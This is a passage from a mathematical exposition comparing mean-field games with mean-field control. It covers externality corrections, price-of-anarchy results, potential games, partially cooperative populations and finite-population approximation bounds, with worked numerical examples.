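Here ∂_μ is the Lions derivative, X̃ is the state of another agent drawn at random, and the expectation averages over X̃. The second term is the average effect that a small change in this agent's state has on other agents' final costs. The same correction for f applies at every earlier time, and the two systems of equations are otherwise identical. Carmona and Delarue (2013), in *Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations and Controlled McKean Vlasov Dynamics*, prove a version of this principle for more general controlled dynamics.

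The two problems differ by one term, so adding that term to each agent's cost should turn the game into the control problem. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues prove that, under convexity and regularity conditions, the equilibrium is then the MFC solution, even though each agent still minimizes only its own cost. Economists call this added charge a Pigouvian tax. In the two-road example, the tax is a toll of x on road B. With half the drivers on each road, the toll is 0.5, so both roads cost 1 and nobody wants to switch. The toll raises an average of 0.25 per driver, and refunding that amount to every driver lowers each driver's cost to 0.75, the average cost in the planner's solution.

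If agents affect each other in pairs and the effect is mutual, MFC gives the same answer as a game with the interaction cost doubled. Suppose f(x, μ) is the average of φ(x − y) over the other agents' positions y, with φ(z) = φ(−z). Each agent then adds as much to the others' total cost as they add to its own, so the externality term equals f, and MFC counts the interaction cost as 2f.

### A linear-quadratic example

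In *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, Carmona and colleagues work out a case with explicit formulas. All agents start at x0 and again choose their speed α, at a cost of α²/2 per unit of time. At time T, an agent at x pays

½(qx + pm)²

where m is the population mean at that time, and q and p are constants. If q and p are both 1, for instance, each agent wants its own position plus the population's mean position to be close to zero.

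Without noise, the cheapest way to get from x0 to x is at constant speed, for an effort cost of (x − x0)²/(2T). An agent in the MFG takes m as given and minimises this plus the final cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(x − x0)/T + q(qx + pm) = 0

All agents solve the same problem, so x = m at an equilibrium, and the terminal mean is

m = x0 / (1 + q(q + p)T)

The planner knows that m moves with x. It sets x = m before differentiating and minimises (m − x0)²/(2T) + ½(q + p)²m², which gives

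m = x0 / (1 + (q + p)²T)

The planner's derivative contains (q + p)²m, while the agent's contains q(q + p)m. The difference, p(q + p)m, is the externality term, which is the derivative of the final cost with respect to m with the agent's x held fixed. Both formulas for the mean still hold with noise.

When q, p, T and x0 are all 1, the terminal mean is 1/3 in the mean-field game (MFG) and 1/5 in mean-field control (MFC). The social cost is 4/9 in the MFG and 2/5 in MFC. Selfish agents end too far from zero because each ignores that moving closer to zero also helps the others.

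If all agents follow the planner and end at 0.2, each has a cost of 0.40. A single agent can reduce its cost to 0.36 by stopping at 0.4 while the others still end at 0.2. But if all agents stop at 0.4, each has a cost of 0.50, and the best response is to go on to 0.3. Repeated best responses give 0.35, then 0.325, and converge to 1/3.

Other parameters give quite different comparisons:

| q | p | T | Terminal mean, MFG | Terminal mean, MFC |
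|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x0/3 | x0/5 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | x0 | x0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.9 | 10 x0 | 0.53 x0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | none | x0/2 |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −x0 | x0/3 |

When p = −q, each agent's penalty depends only on its distance from the mean. Shifting the mean helps the agents on one side as much as it hurts those on the other, so the externality term is zero and mean-field control and mean-field games give the same answer.

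With q = 1 and p = −2, each agent wants to end at twice the population mean. For T = 1, its best response to a mean of m is to end at m + x0/2. The agents can't all end ahead of their own average, so no equilibrium exists unless x0 is zero, in which case every m is an equilibrium. The planner's problem still has a solution, which sends everyone to x0/2. At T = 0.9 an equilibrium exists, but the agents end at ten times their starting position because each tries to get ahead of the others.

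### A minimum and a fixed point

In the linear-quadratic example, the planner minimises a parabola in m that opens upwards for all q and p, so there is exactly one minimum. An equilibrium of the MFG is a value of m whose best response is m itself. The best response is a straight line in m with slope −qpT/(1 + q²T), which equals 1 for q = 1, p = −2 and T = 1. The line is then parallel to x = m and never meets it, so the game has no equilibrium, even though each agent's problem is convex and has a unique solution.

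The planner's minimisation problem also has a symmetry. Its first-order conditions are the derivatives of one function, so a change in π(b) affects the condition for a exactly as a change in π(a) affects the condition for b. Rewards in a game need not have this symmetry. For example, if people choose between driving a car and a truck, trucks may slow cars down more than cars slow trucks down. According to Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam's *Control and Nash games with mean field effect*, the fixed-point approach in linear-quadratic models leads to non-symmetric equations that do not come from any control problem.

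Some games have the symmetry, and their equilibria satisfy the first-order conditions of a function other than the social cost. In the two-road example, the equilibrium minimises (1 − x) + x²/2, whereas the planner minimises (1 − x) + x².

Existence theorems for the two problems therefore rest on different conditions. For the MFG, Carmona and colleagues assume that costs are convex in the agent's own state and control when the distribution is held fixed, and that a further condition keeps the population mean from growing without bound. They then prove that at least one solution exists. For MFC, they assume that costs are jointly convex in the state and the population average, and prove that exactly one solution exists.

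Another of their examples has the final cost r x m², where r is now a constant. For a fixed m this is linear in x, so the agent's problem is convex, but the cost is not jointly convex in x and m. The two first-order conditions are

MFG: rTm² + m − x0 = 0

MFC: 3rTm² + m − x0 = 0

The factor 3 arises because the planner differentiates rm³, while the agent differentiates rxm² with m fixed. With r = −1, T = 1 and x0 = 1/12, the MFG has two solutions, m = (3 ± √6)/6, or about 0.09 and 0.91. The MFC condition has one root, m = 1/6, but this is not a minimum, because the slope of the planner's cost, −3(m − 1/6)², is negative on both sides of it. The cost falls without limit as m grows, so MFC has no solution.

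For uniqueness in an MFG, the usual condition is monotonicity, which says that crowding makes an action or state less attractive. With a single choice, its strict form is

Σ_a (r(a, π) − r(a, π′)) (π(a) − π′(a)) < 0 for any two different π and π′

If π and π′ were both equilibria, an agent could not gain by switching from either one to the other while the shares stayed fixed. Adding the two corresponding inequalities gives a sum of at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

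Monotonicity does not make the planner's solution unique. Suppose two identical roads each have a travel time of 1 − e^(−10x) when a share x of the drivers uses them. More traffic always means more delay, so the only equilibrium puts half the drivers on each road, with an average travel time of 0.993. Adding cars to a jammed road barely increases its travel time, so the planner puts about 90% of the drivers on one road and the remaining 10% on the other, which lowers the average to 0.963. Either road can be the less crowded one, so MFC has two solutions while the MFG has only one.

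When costs jump, the two problems can have the same first-order conditions but different answers. Carmona and colleagues study firms that pay a penalty for emissions above a cap only if average emissions also exceed it. In a simple version without noise, let the cap be 10 tons per firm, the penalty 2 per ton and the cost of cutting z tons z²/2, and let each firm emit 11 tons if it does nothing. If firms expect the average to exceed the cap, each cuts one ton, which brings the average to exactly 10, so no penalty applies. If they expect no penalty, nobody cuts and the average is 11. Neither expectation comes true, so the MFG has no equilibrium. The planner has every firm cut one ton, at a cost of 0.5 each. Away from the cap, a small change in the average does not switch the penalty on or off, so the externality term is zero and both problems have the same first-order conditions. But the planner's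 solution is exactly at the cap, where the derivative does not exist.

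## How large the gap is and when it disappears

### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of the gap is the price of anarchy, which computer scientists introduced for games with finitely many players. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, define it for the mean-field case as

price of anarchy = (highest social cost of any mean-field equilibrium) / (lowest social cost in MFC)

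The ratio is at least 1, because the planner could always copy an equilibrium policy. In the two-road example it is 1/0.75 = 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it is at most 4/3 on every road network where travel times are straight-line functions of traffic.

Mean-field games in general have no such upper bound. In the earlier linear-quadratic example with q = 1 and p = −2, each agent wants to end at twice the population mean. Without noise and for T below 1, the ratio is ((1 + T)/(1 − T))². It is 9 at T = 0.5 and 361 at T = 0.9, and it grows without limit as T approaches 1, where the equilibrium ceases to exist.

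The ratio also depends on what the cost includes. If every driver in the two-road example spends another unit of time parking, the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 2/1.75, or about 1.14, although nobody drives differently and selfish driving still wastes 0.25 units of time per driver. When costs can be zero or negative, the ratio may have no useful meaning. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, therefore study the difference between the two costs instead.

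### An exact formula for linear-quadratic models

Carmona and colleagues compute the price of anarchy for models in which an agent's state x changes at the rate

b1 x + b̄1 m + b2 α + b̄2 ν

plus random noise. Here α is the agent's control, m is the population's mean state and ν is its mean control. The agent pays a running cost of

½ [ q x² + q̄(x − sm)² + r α² + r̄(α − s̄ν)² ]

and a final cost that has the form of the first two terms, with its own weights. Agents can thus affect each other through their controls as well as their states. The coefficients are constant and non-negative, and a few further conditions ensure that each problem has exactly one solution.

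If noise pushes an agent away from the mean, the agent corrects for it in the same way in both solutions. Only the path of the mean differs. In terms of controls, the formula for the difference in social cost is

social cost in MFG − social cost in MFC = ½ R ∫ d_t² dt, where R = r + r̄(1 − s̄)²

The quantity d_t is the difference between the mean control the agents use in equilibrium at time t and the one a planner would choose if it took over the population from then on.

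The formula also works for the earlier linear-quadratic example with q, p, T and x0 all equal to 1. The selfish agents move towards zero at a constant speed of 2/3. A planner who took over at time t would choose a speed that is higher by 2/(3(5 − 4t)), which gives 0.8 at the start and approaches 4/3 near the end. Half the integral of the square of this difference from t = 0 to t = 1 is 2/45, which equals the difference between the two social costs, 4/9 and 2/5.

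Noise adds the same amount to both social costs, so it leaves the difference unchanged and brings the ratio closer to 1. If the population's mean starts at zero, it stays there in both solutions, and the ratio is exactly 1.

For any other starting mean, and with b̄1 = 0, the ratio is 1 if and only if

λ(q + q̄(1 − s)) = q + q̄(1 − s)²

and the weights in the final cost satisfy the same equation. The factor λ is

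λ = b2/(b2 + b̄2) × (r + r̄(1 − s̄)²)/(r + r̄(1 − s̄))

Without interaction through controls, λ is 1 and the condition becomes q̄s(1 − s) = 0. This holds only if the mean plays no part in an agent's cost, or if s = 1 and agents are penalized for their distance from the mean, which causes no externality, as in the earlier example with p = −q. If b̄1 is positive, agents also affect each other's movements, and this effect has to cancel the effect on costs at every moment, which happens only for special combinations of parameters.

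The ratio also tends to 1 as the penalty on control grows (r or r̄ goes to infinity). Selfish agents and the planner then both stop applying control, so the population evolves the same way in either case. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean only that the agents can do little to change the outcome, even if their interests conflict. If control instead becomes very powerful (b2 goes to infinity) and agents interact only through their states, the ratio stays above 1 unless q̄s(1 − s) = 0.

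As b̄1 goes to infinity, the ratio does too, because the equilibrium cost grows like b̄1² and the planner's only like b̄1. A large b̄1 means that the population's mean pushes every agent further from zero. The planner does best with a short, strong correction that brings the mean close to zero, which leaves little push to resist. In equilibrium, each agent resists the push on itself but ignores how its own position adds to the push on others, so the mean falls slowly and the agents incur the cost of resisting it for the whole period.

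In their numerical study, Carmona and colleagues start all agents at 1 and set T to 1, the three parameters of type s to 0.5 and every other coefficient to 1. They then vary one parameter at a time and plot the ratio. At the starting values, their formulas give these results:

| Agents interact through | Price of anarchy | Price of anarchy without noise |
|---|---|---|
| States and controls | 1.04 | 1.15 |
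| States only | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Controls only | 1.03 | 1.09 |

With noise, the loss from selfish behaviour is thus only 3% or 4%. In the first row, though, noise causes about 70% of the planner's cost, and no policy could remove that part.

### Efficiency from every starting point

Cardaliaguet and Rainer allow much more general costs. Their agents choose how fast to move and are subject to independent noise. Their efficiency condition requires a separable cost, that is, the sum of a term for the agent's own position and speed and a term F(x, m) for the effect of the population m on an agent at x. There may also be a final cost that depends on x and m.

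They call a game globally efficient if, from every starting time and distribution, at least one equilibrium achieves the planner's cost. They prove that this holds if and only if

F(x, m) = G(m) + (δG/δm)(m, x)

for some function G of the distribution, and the final cost has the same form with a function of its own. Here δG/δm is the flat derivative, shifted by a constant so that its average over the population is zero. Averaging both sides over the population then shows that G(m) must be the average of F. An agent at x therefore has to pay the average cost plus exactly the rate at which extra agents at x raise that average. This is the same as requiring the externality term to be zero at every position and for every distribution. The cost of speed does not enter the condition, which Cardaliaguet and Rainer call surprising.

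The theorem guarantees an efficient equilibrium, but there may also be inefficient ones, so a globally efficient game can still have a price of anarchy above 1.

For agents on a line, one function that works is the variance of their positions. If G is the variance V, then δG/δm is (x − mean)² − V, and F is (x − mean)². Suppose the agents move for one unit of time without noise, starting with a variance of 1. Each agent's cost is half its squared speed per unit of time, plus a final cost of ½(x − mean)². Selfish agents and the planner both halve each agent's distance from the mean, for an average cost of 0.25.

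Now let the final cost be half the average squared distance to the other agents, which equals ½(x − mean)² + ½V. A single agent in the MFG cannot change V, so the equilibrium stays the same, at an average cost of 0.375. The planner can change V, and lowers the average cost to 0.333 by reducing each agent's distance from the mean to a third of its initial value. The same equilibrium is therefore efficient in the first game but not in this one. In general, adding a term that depends only on m never changes the game's equilibrium but usually changes the planner's solution, so the equilibrium is efficient only if this term has exactly the right form.

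That is why efficient games are rare. Cardaliaguet and Rainer go through several standard types of F, with no final cost:

- If F is an average of pairwise costs φ(x, y) over the other agents' positions y, the game is globally efficient only if φ does not depend on y. The agents then do not interact at all.
- If F depends only on m, so that everybody pays the same, F must be constant. Otherwise nobody pays to improve it, as in the earlier team example with a small penalty for moving.

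When the externality is not zero, they bound the cost difference from both sides. Let I be the integral, over time and space, of the squared externality from the running cost along the equilibrium path, and let J be the corresponding integral for the final cost. The bounds are

I²/C₁ + J⁴/C₂ ≤ cost difference ≤ C₃ √(I + J)

In the lower bound, the time interval I leaves out a short period at the start and another at the end, and C₁ depends on how short they are. This bound holds for every equilibrium and does not require a separable cost or convexity, but its proof assumes smooth costs and simple dynamics in which agents choose their speed without limit. The upper bound requires a separable cost, a smooth and positive starting density, and population averages of F and of the final cost that are convex functions of m.

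If there is no final cost and the externality halves everywhere, the value of I falls to a quarter, so the lower bound falls by a factor of 16 and the upper bound by a factor of 2. For small externalities, the exact linear-quadratic formula falls by a factor of about 4, because it is quadratic in the control difference, which is roughly proportional to the externality. The constants in the bounds depend on the smoothness of the costs, the horizon and the starting distribution, and Cardaliaguet and Rainer give no numerical values for them. Their bounds therefore establish that the gap is small when the externality is small, but they can't establish that it is below 5% in a particular application.

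### Potential games and the wrong objective

In some games, called potential games, F is the derivative of a single function of the distribution, the potential. The equilibrium of a potential game satisfies the first-order conditions of a control problem in which one planner minimises the cost of control plus the potential. The potential usually differs from the social cost, as in the two-road example, so the equilibrium need not be socially optimal.

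Suppose that many users each send one job to one of two servers. Server A has a delay of x, the share of jobs it receives. Server B has a delay of 1 − x plus a fixed 0.5 for its slower connection. In equilibrium both delays are equal, so x = 1.5 − x and x = 0.75. This x minimises the potential

P(x) = x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2 + 0.5(1 − x)

whereas the average delay is

C(x) = x² + (1 − x)² + 0.5(1 − x)

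Adding the jobs one at a time and summing each job's delay when it arrives gives the potential. This sum leaves out the delay that each new job causes for the earlier ones, so the potential contains only half of the total delay from congestion.

| | Share on server A | Potential | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.750 |
| Planner's solution | 0.625 | 0.453 | 0.719 |

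Moving from the planner's solution to the equilibrium lowers the potential at every step but raises the average delay. Training a policy to minimise the potential may therefore steadily improve the objective while making users worse off.

Without the fixed delay of 0.5, both solutions split the jobs equally. There is still an externality, but because the servers are identical, it is the same on both and does not affect the choice between them.

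Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues find the same factor of one half in continuous time. When pairwise costs are convex and depend only on the distance between two agents, the equilibrium minimises the cost of control plus half of the total interaction cost.

Cardaliaguet and Rainer normalise F so that its average over the population is zero for every distribution. They show that a potential game is then globally efficient only if F is zero everywhere. The planner has no interaction cost to reduce, so any effort the agents put into reaching better positions is wasted.

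### Charging part of the externality

The corrective charge described earlier equals the externality term, which is x for server A and 1 − x for server B. At the planner's x = 0.625, delay plus charge is 1.25 on both servers.

A regulator may prefer to introduce the charge gradually. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues therefore define λ-interpolated games, in which agents pay a fraction λ of the full charge. (This λ is unrelated to the factor in the linear-quadratic condition.) The same equilibrium conditions describe partly altruistic agents, who each give weight 1 − λ to their own cost with the population held fixed, and weight λ to the social cost if everyone changed policy together.

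For the two servers, the equilibrium share on A is

x = 1/2 + 1/(4(1 + λ))

With half the charge, x is 0.667 and the average delay, not counting the charge, is 0.722. Half the charge removes 89% of the excess over the planner's 0.719 because the average delay is nearly flat around its minimum.

Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues prove that, under such a charge, the social cost of the equilibrium never rises as λ increases if the game satisfies the monotonicity condition. If monotonicity is strict, the cost falls with every increase in λ below 1, and there is at most one equilibrium for each such λ. At λ = 1 the planner's problem may still have several solutions, and following the equilibrium as λ approaches 1 can help select one.

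They also construct a different change to the running cost that gives selfish agents the same expected remaining cost, at every time and position, as they would have under the planner. But the agents generally still behave differently from how the planner would direct them, so equal costs in a modified game don't show that the agents have adopted the planner's policy.

### Populations that are only partly cooperative

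Without a charge, agents may leave the planner's solution. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues define the price of instability as the amount a single agent can save by deviating from the MFC policy, which equals that policy's exploitability in an infinite population. In the server example, a user who follows the planner has an expected delay of 0.719, while one who always picks A has a delay of 0.625, so the price of instability is 0.094.

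The paper shows that the price of instability is zero only if the externality's slope vanishes along the planner's entire path, and describes this case as untypical. The price of instability is also a poor measure of how much the population stands to lose. It can be low even when the price of anarchy is very high, if each deviation gains little but the population ends up in a much worse equilibrium once everyone deviates.

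In their p-partial games, a share p of the agents behaves selfishly and the rest keep using the original MFC policy. The selfish agents know what the others are doing and reach an equilibrium among themselves. Such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, and it is unique if p is small enough. In the server example, the delays are as follows:

| Selfish share of users | Delay of selfish users | Delay of the others | Average delay |
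|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 10% | 0.663 | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| 20% | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| One third or more | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

When fewer than a quarter of the users are selfish, the selfish users do better than anyone does under full cooperation, but they make the others worse off. Once a third of the users are selfish, planning no longer has any benefit. The loss also depends heavily on how selfishness is spread through the population. If all users pay half the charge, they keep 89% of the benefit, but if half of them are selfish and the other half follow the planner's old policy, they keep none.

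However, the old policy is no longer the best one for the cooperative half. If these users adjust to the selfish ones by sending three quarters of their jobs to server B, the share on A returns to 0.625 and the average delay to 0.719. The cooperative users then have an average delay of 0.813, compared with 0.625 for the selfish ones, so this works only if they accept the longer delay.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) applies both kinds of mixture to shared resources, using fishing as the example. In an ordinary MFG, one fisher has no effect on the fish stock, so overuse is built into the model. But the political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that real communities often avoid overuse through mutual restraint. To allow for such restraint, Dayanıklı and Laurière use one model in which every fisher is partly altruistic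 and another in which some fishers cooperate fully and the rest do not cooperate at all.

There is also some evidence from small groups of AI agents. "Worse Together" (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. We would expect a gap in this direction between selfish agents and a planner. But the study does not test a mean-field limit, so it does not show how large the gap would be in a very large population.

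## How accurately mean-field control solves a finite cooperative problem

If the agents really do cooperate, selfish deviations no longer matter. The only error left in MFC then comes from replacing N agents with infinitely many. Write J_N(π) for the average reward when all N agents use policy π, J(π) for the reward of the same policy in an infinite population, and π* for the MFC policy. "MFC approximates the team problem" can mean any of three things:

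- J_N(π) is close to J(π) for a given policy π.
- J_N(π*) is close to the best reward that N agents can achieve, so π* has a small optimality gap.
- The best reward that N agents can achieve is close to J(π*).

The first claim implies the other two if it holds with the same error e for every policy in some class. Let π̃ be the best N-agent policy in that class. Then

J_N(π*) ≥ J(π*) − e ≥ J(π̃) − e ≥ J_N(π̃) − 2e

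The MFC policy therefore loses at most 2e, and the two best values differ by at most e. The bound e has to hold for all policies because π̃ can change with N. If the best policy for N agents reacted more sharply to the distribution as N grew, the error for these policies could stay large even though it vanished for each fixed policy.

The third claim does not imply the second. In the earlier example, a bridge closes when more than half of the agents are on it. Suppose that each agent on the open bridge earns 1 and all others earn nothing. The best average reward is 0.5 both in the infinite population and with 100 agents, where a planner can achieve it by sending exactly 50 onto the bridge. But if each of the 100 agents follows the MFC policy independently, taking the bridge with probability 0.5, the bridge closes nearly half the time and the average reward is 0.25. The average rises to 0.39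 if each agent takes the bridge with probability 0.4, because the number on the bridge then rarely exceeds 50.

### The proof for identical agents

*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves the first claim for finite states and actions in discrete time. Rewards and transitions may depend on the share of agents in each state and the share taking each action. All agents use the same policy, which may depend on the population's distribution. The proof assumes that rewards, transitions and policies are Lipschitz, with constants L_r, L_P and L_π, and that rewards are at most R in absolute value. It tracks the error through one period and then sums the errors across periods.

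The first error comes from the agents' actions. Given their states, the agents draw actions independently, so the realised action shares differ from the expected ones. The distance between the two is the largest value one can get by giving each action a sign, +1 or −1, and adding up the signed differences. Each choice of signs yields an average of N independent terms, which is of order 1/√N. There are 2^|A| choices, and taking the largest adds a factor of √|A|. The expected distance is at most

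√(8 ln 2 · |A| / N)

With 10 actions and 10,000 agents, this is 0.074. The true average is about 0.024 when all ten actions are equally likely, so this step overstates the error by a factor of about three.

The next states bring three further errors. Agents that take the same action in the same state still land in different places by chance, which adds at most √(8 ln 2 · |S| / N). The agents' actual moves also follow their realised actions instead of the expected mix, which adds the same amount again. Finally, the realised action shares affect everyone's transition probabilities, which adds L_P times the first error. The fresh error per period is therefore at most

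b = (2√|S| + L_P √|A|) · √(8 ln 2 / N)

Any error already in the distribution passes through the population operator, which multiplies it by at most

K = (1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_π)

The 1 in the first bracket accounts for agents that move from the wrong state. The 2L_P accounts for how errors in the state and action shares affect every agent's transitions. The second bracket accounts for policies that react to the distribution. If the error starts at zero, it is at most b(1 + K + … + K^(t−1)) after t periods.

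The Lipschitz condition on rewards then turns errors in the distribution into errors in reward. In period t, the average reward is off by at most (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_π) times the error in the state shares, plus L_r times the error in the action shares. Discounting multiplies this by γ^t. The sum over all periods contains the series 1 + γK + (γK)² + …, which is finite only if γK is below 1. Under that condition, Gu and colleagues obtain

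|J_N(π) − J(π)| ≤ C/√N

for every policy in the class, where C does not depend on N. It follows that for any ε₁ > 0 and large enough N, a policy within ε₂ of the MFC optimum is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the best N-agent policy in the class. A corollary puts the two best values within C/√N of each other if both problems have an optimal policy that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. An optimal policy that switches abruptly at some distribution would not.

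The condition γK < 1 is restrictive. Even if policies ignore the distribution, so that L_π = 0, a discount factor of 0.9 requires L_P below 0.056, and 0.99 requires L_P below 0.0051. With L_P = 0.056, moving the entire population from one state to another can change an agent's transition probabilities by at most about 5.6 percentage points. In the earlier infection example, L_P is 0.5, so K is 2 and the theorem applies only to discount factors below 0.5.

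MFC does not stop working when γK exceeds 1. The series diverges because the proof lets the error grow forever, whereas the average reward in any period can be off by at most 2R. One can use the growing bound until it reaches that ceiling, which happens after about ln(√N)/ln K periods, and the ceiling from then on. The total error is then of order

N^(−a), with a = ln(1/γ) / (2 ln K)

For γ = 0.9 and K = 1.5, a is 0.13, so halving the bound takes about 200 times as many agents. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process* (Motte and Pham, 2023) states a result of this general form, in which the error is the sampling error raised to an explicit power between 0 and 1.

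### What the constants do to the bound

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* works out the constants for a nearly identical model. Without constraints, the error in that paper is at most

(1/√N) · (1/(1 − γ)) · [ R + L_r √|A| + (√|S| + √|A|) · (2 + L_P) · D · γ/(1 − γK) ]

where D = R + 2L_r + L_π(R + L_r), and K = 1 + 2L_P + L_π(1 + L_P) is slightly smaller than before. The error is of order (√|S| + √|A|)/√N. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10,000 agents, this is 0.063 before constants. If rewards and transitions do not depend on the action shares, the order improves to √|S|/√N, or 0.032.

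The constants can be far larger than one would expect from these numbers. For example, when R = L_r = 1, L_P = 0.02, L_π = 0 and γ = 0.9, agents barely affect each other's movements, yet the bound for 10,000 agents is 54. Total discounted rewards in this problem lie between −10 and 10, so the rewards of any two policies differ by at most 20, and a bound of 54 gives no information. Reducing the bound to 1, a tenth of the largest possible reward, takes about 30 million agents.

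I think MFC can be useful with far fewer than millions of agents. In the two-road example, the loss from copying the MFC policy is only 1/(4N). Gu and colleagues report that their MFC-based learning algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent algorithms on a traffic congestion problem once N was above about 50. That experiment does not measure the approximation error directly, but it suggests that MFC is useful at sizes where the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The bounds are more informative about scaling. Four times as many agents halve the error bound, and four times as many states and actions double it.

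### Constraints and safety margins

The constrained version of the problem adds a second quantity, such as spending, whose discounted average must stay within a budget. The constrained-MARL paper gives the example of a planner who allocates money to repair infrastructure after a disaster. A policy that exactly uses up the budget in one case, whether N agents or the infinite population, may exceed it in the other. The two problems therefore allow different policies, so one cannot compare their best values directly.

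The solution is to give MFC a slightly smaller budget. Let G be the largest possible difference in spending between the two populations under the same policy, which is of order 1/√N. Then:

- If a policy stays G below the budget in the infinite population, N agents can afford it.
- If N agents stay 2G below the budget, their policy stays at least G below it in the infinite population.

The MFC problem with its budget cut by G therefore lies between two N-agent problems, one with the full budget and one with the budget cut by 2G. What remains is to show that cutting the team's budget by 2G does not cost it much. This requires at least one policy that stays under the budget by some fixed amount z. The total error is then at most the error in rewards plus

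(4G/z) · R/(1 − γ)

If R/(1 − γ) is 10 and z is 0.5, each unit of G adds 80 to the bound. The guarantee is weak when even the policy that uses the least of the budget barely stays within it. But for large enough N, the policy computed with the reduced budget meets the original constraint, and its loss in reward is of order (√|S| + √|A|)/√N.

### Shared policies and assigned roles

The theorem of Gu and colleagues compares the MFC policy only with other policies that all agents share. A real team could also give different jobs to agents in identical situations. In the earlier example of 100 agents who should split evenly between left and right, a planner who assigns roles achieves zero loss, while the best shared policy is for each agent to flip a fair coin. If the loss is |x − 1/2| instead of its square, where x is the share that goes left, the average loss from coin flips is 0.04, or about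 0.4/√N for N agents. Since the loss is zero in an infinite population, this example also shows that nobody can improve the theorem's 1/√N rate without assuming more than Lipschitz rewards.

Assigning agents different roles can therefore help, but the advantage disappears as N goes to infinity. Motte and Pham show that the values of N-agent problems still converge to the MFC value when agents may follow different strategies. They also show how to construct nearly optimal N-agent policies from nearly optimal mean-field ones. A planner who can address agents individually can recover much of the loss by using quotas. If the MFC policy sends 30% of the agents in some state left, the planner picks 30% of them, rounded to a whole number, to go left. This reduces the error in the action shares from order 1/√N to order 1/N, though the agents' transitions remain random.

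In continuous time, a shared policy that reacts to the empirical distribution can do exactly as well as any assignment of roles, at every N. *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* considers agents who control the rates at which they jump between finitely many states. Two agents almost never jump at the same instant, so the team's Bellman equation is a sum with one term per agent. Each term depends only on that agent's state, the empirical distribution, and how much the team's value would change if only that agent moved. Two agents in the same state have identical terms, so the same action is best for both.

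For example, suppose 100 agents start in the right-hand room of two, with the same loss |x − 1/2| at a deadline. They can all follow the rule "leave at the maximum rate until half of us have left, then stay". If the deadline is long enough, the loss is almost zero. The agents coordinate by observing the population, and which agents end up in which room is random.

This no longer works if agents see only their own state and the time. Each agent then leaves independently, and the best policy is to leave with probability 1/2 by the deadline, which gives an average loss of 0.04. The same paper proves that this kind of loss is at most of order 1/√N. If all agents use a policy that depends only on time and their own state and is within ε of optimal for MFC, their cost is within C/√N + ε of the best cost of a team that sees everything. The paper also remarks that restricting agents to policies that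 depend only on time and their own state does not change the best cost for any N, but the two-room example contradicts this.

When costs and jump rates are smooth, the finite and mean-field values are closer together. The paper cites a result by Kolokoltsov with an error of order 1/N for policies based on time and the agent's own state. With a squared loss in the two-room example, independent agents lose only 1/(4N), as in the earlier coin-flip example.

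### Convergence of the best teams

Lacker (2016), in *Limit theory for controlled McKean-Vlasov dynamics*, proves convergence under much weaker assumptions but without a rate. The agents move continuously with independent noise, and the planner may coordinate them in any way, including by using their past movements. Lacker assumes dynamics that are Lipschitz in the state and the distribution, continuous rewards, a strong enough penalty on large controls, and no shocks common to all agents.

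Suppose teams of growing size N are each within ε_N of their own optimum, with ε_N going to zero. Lacker shows that the empirical distribution of the agents' entire paths and controls then lies within any fixed distance of the set of MFC optima with probability approaching one. If there is only one optimum, the teams' behaviour therefore converges to it. If there are several, a large team is still likely to be close to one of them, but different teams may be close to different ones. In the earlier example with two identical roads, 90% of the drivers could use the first road in one team and the second road in another.

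Conversely, the theorem shows that every MFC optimum is the limit of nearly optimal finite teams, as is every random choice among the optima. A planner can therefore use any optimum in a large team without checking whether it is the "right" one. With an additional convexity assumption, at least one optimum has each agent's control depend only on the time and its own state.

Lacker's proof shows that every sequence of such teams has a convergent subsequence and then identifies the possible limits. This method gives no estimate of how large N has to be.

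### When the error is of order 1/N

Later work gives convergence rates for the value function in a similar continuous-time setting. Agents move in d-dimensional space under independent noise. They choose their velocities at a cost and share another cost that depends on the population's distribution. Let V_N be the lowest cost N agents can achieve and V the lowest cost in MFC, both from the same starting distribution.

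It is comparatively easy to show that V_N cannot be much higher than V, because N agents can copy the MFC policy. It is harder to show that V_N cannot be much lower. The best team may coordinate its agents in complicated ways, and the proof must turn that coordination into a plan for an infinite population, where the distribution moves deterministically. The law of large numbers does not help directly because the agents' controls may be correlated.

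If V is smooth, a short argument shows that the difference between V_N and V is of order 1/N. *An algebraic convergence rate for the optimal control of McKean-Vlasov dynamics* (Cardaliaguet, Daudin and colleagues, 2022) describes the argument, which inserts V into the Bellman equation of the N-agent problem. V satisfies that equation except for a remainder of order 1/N, a sum of N second-derivative terms divided by N².

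The two-road example shows why smoothness helps. To first order, the fluctuations in cost cancel, because the share of drivers on road B is too high as often as it is too low. The remaining error is half the second derivative of the cost times the variance of that share, which gives the 1/(4N) found earlier. The general proof for Lipschitz rewards adds up absolute errors, which don't cancel, so its bound is of order 1/√N.

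V is smooth if the costs are smooth and convex in the distribution. Convexity means that the cost of a mixture of two populations is no higher than the average of their separate costs, which tends to favour spreading out. Without convexity, V can have the kinks mentioned earlier, at distributions where different plans are equally good. Cardaliaguet and colleagues were the first to prove a rate without convexity in this setting. Their bound on the error is of order N^(−β), where β depends on the dimension and, as they note, is not optimal. They divide the agents into groups with similar controls and show that each group's distribution is nearly deterministic.

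### What non-convexity costs

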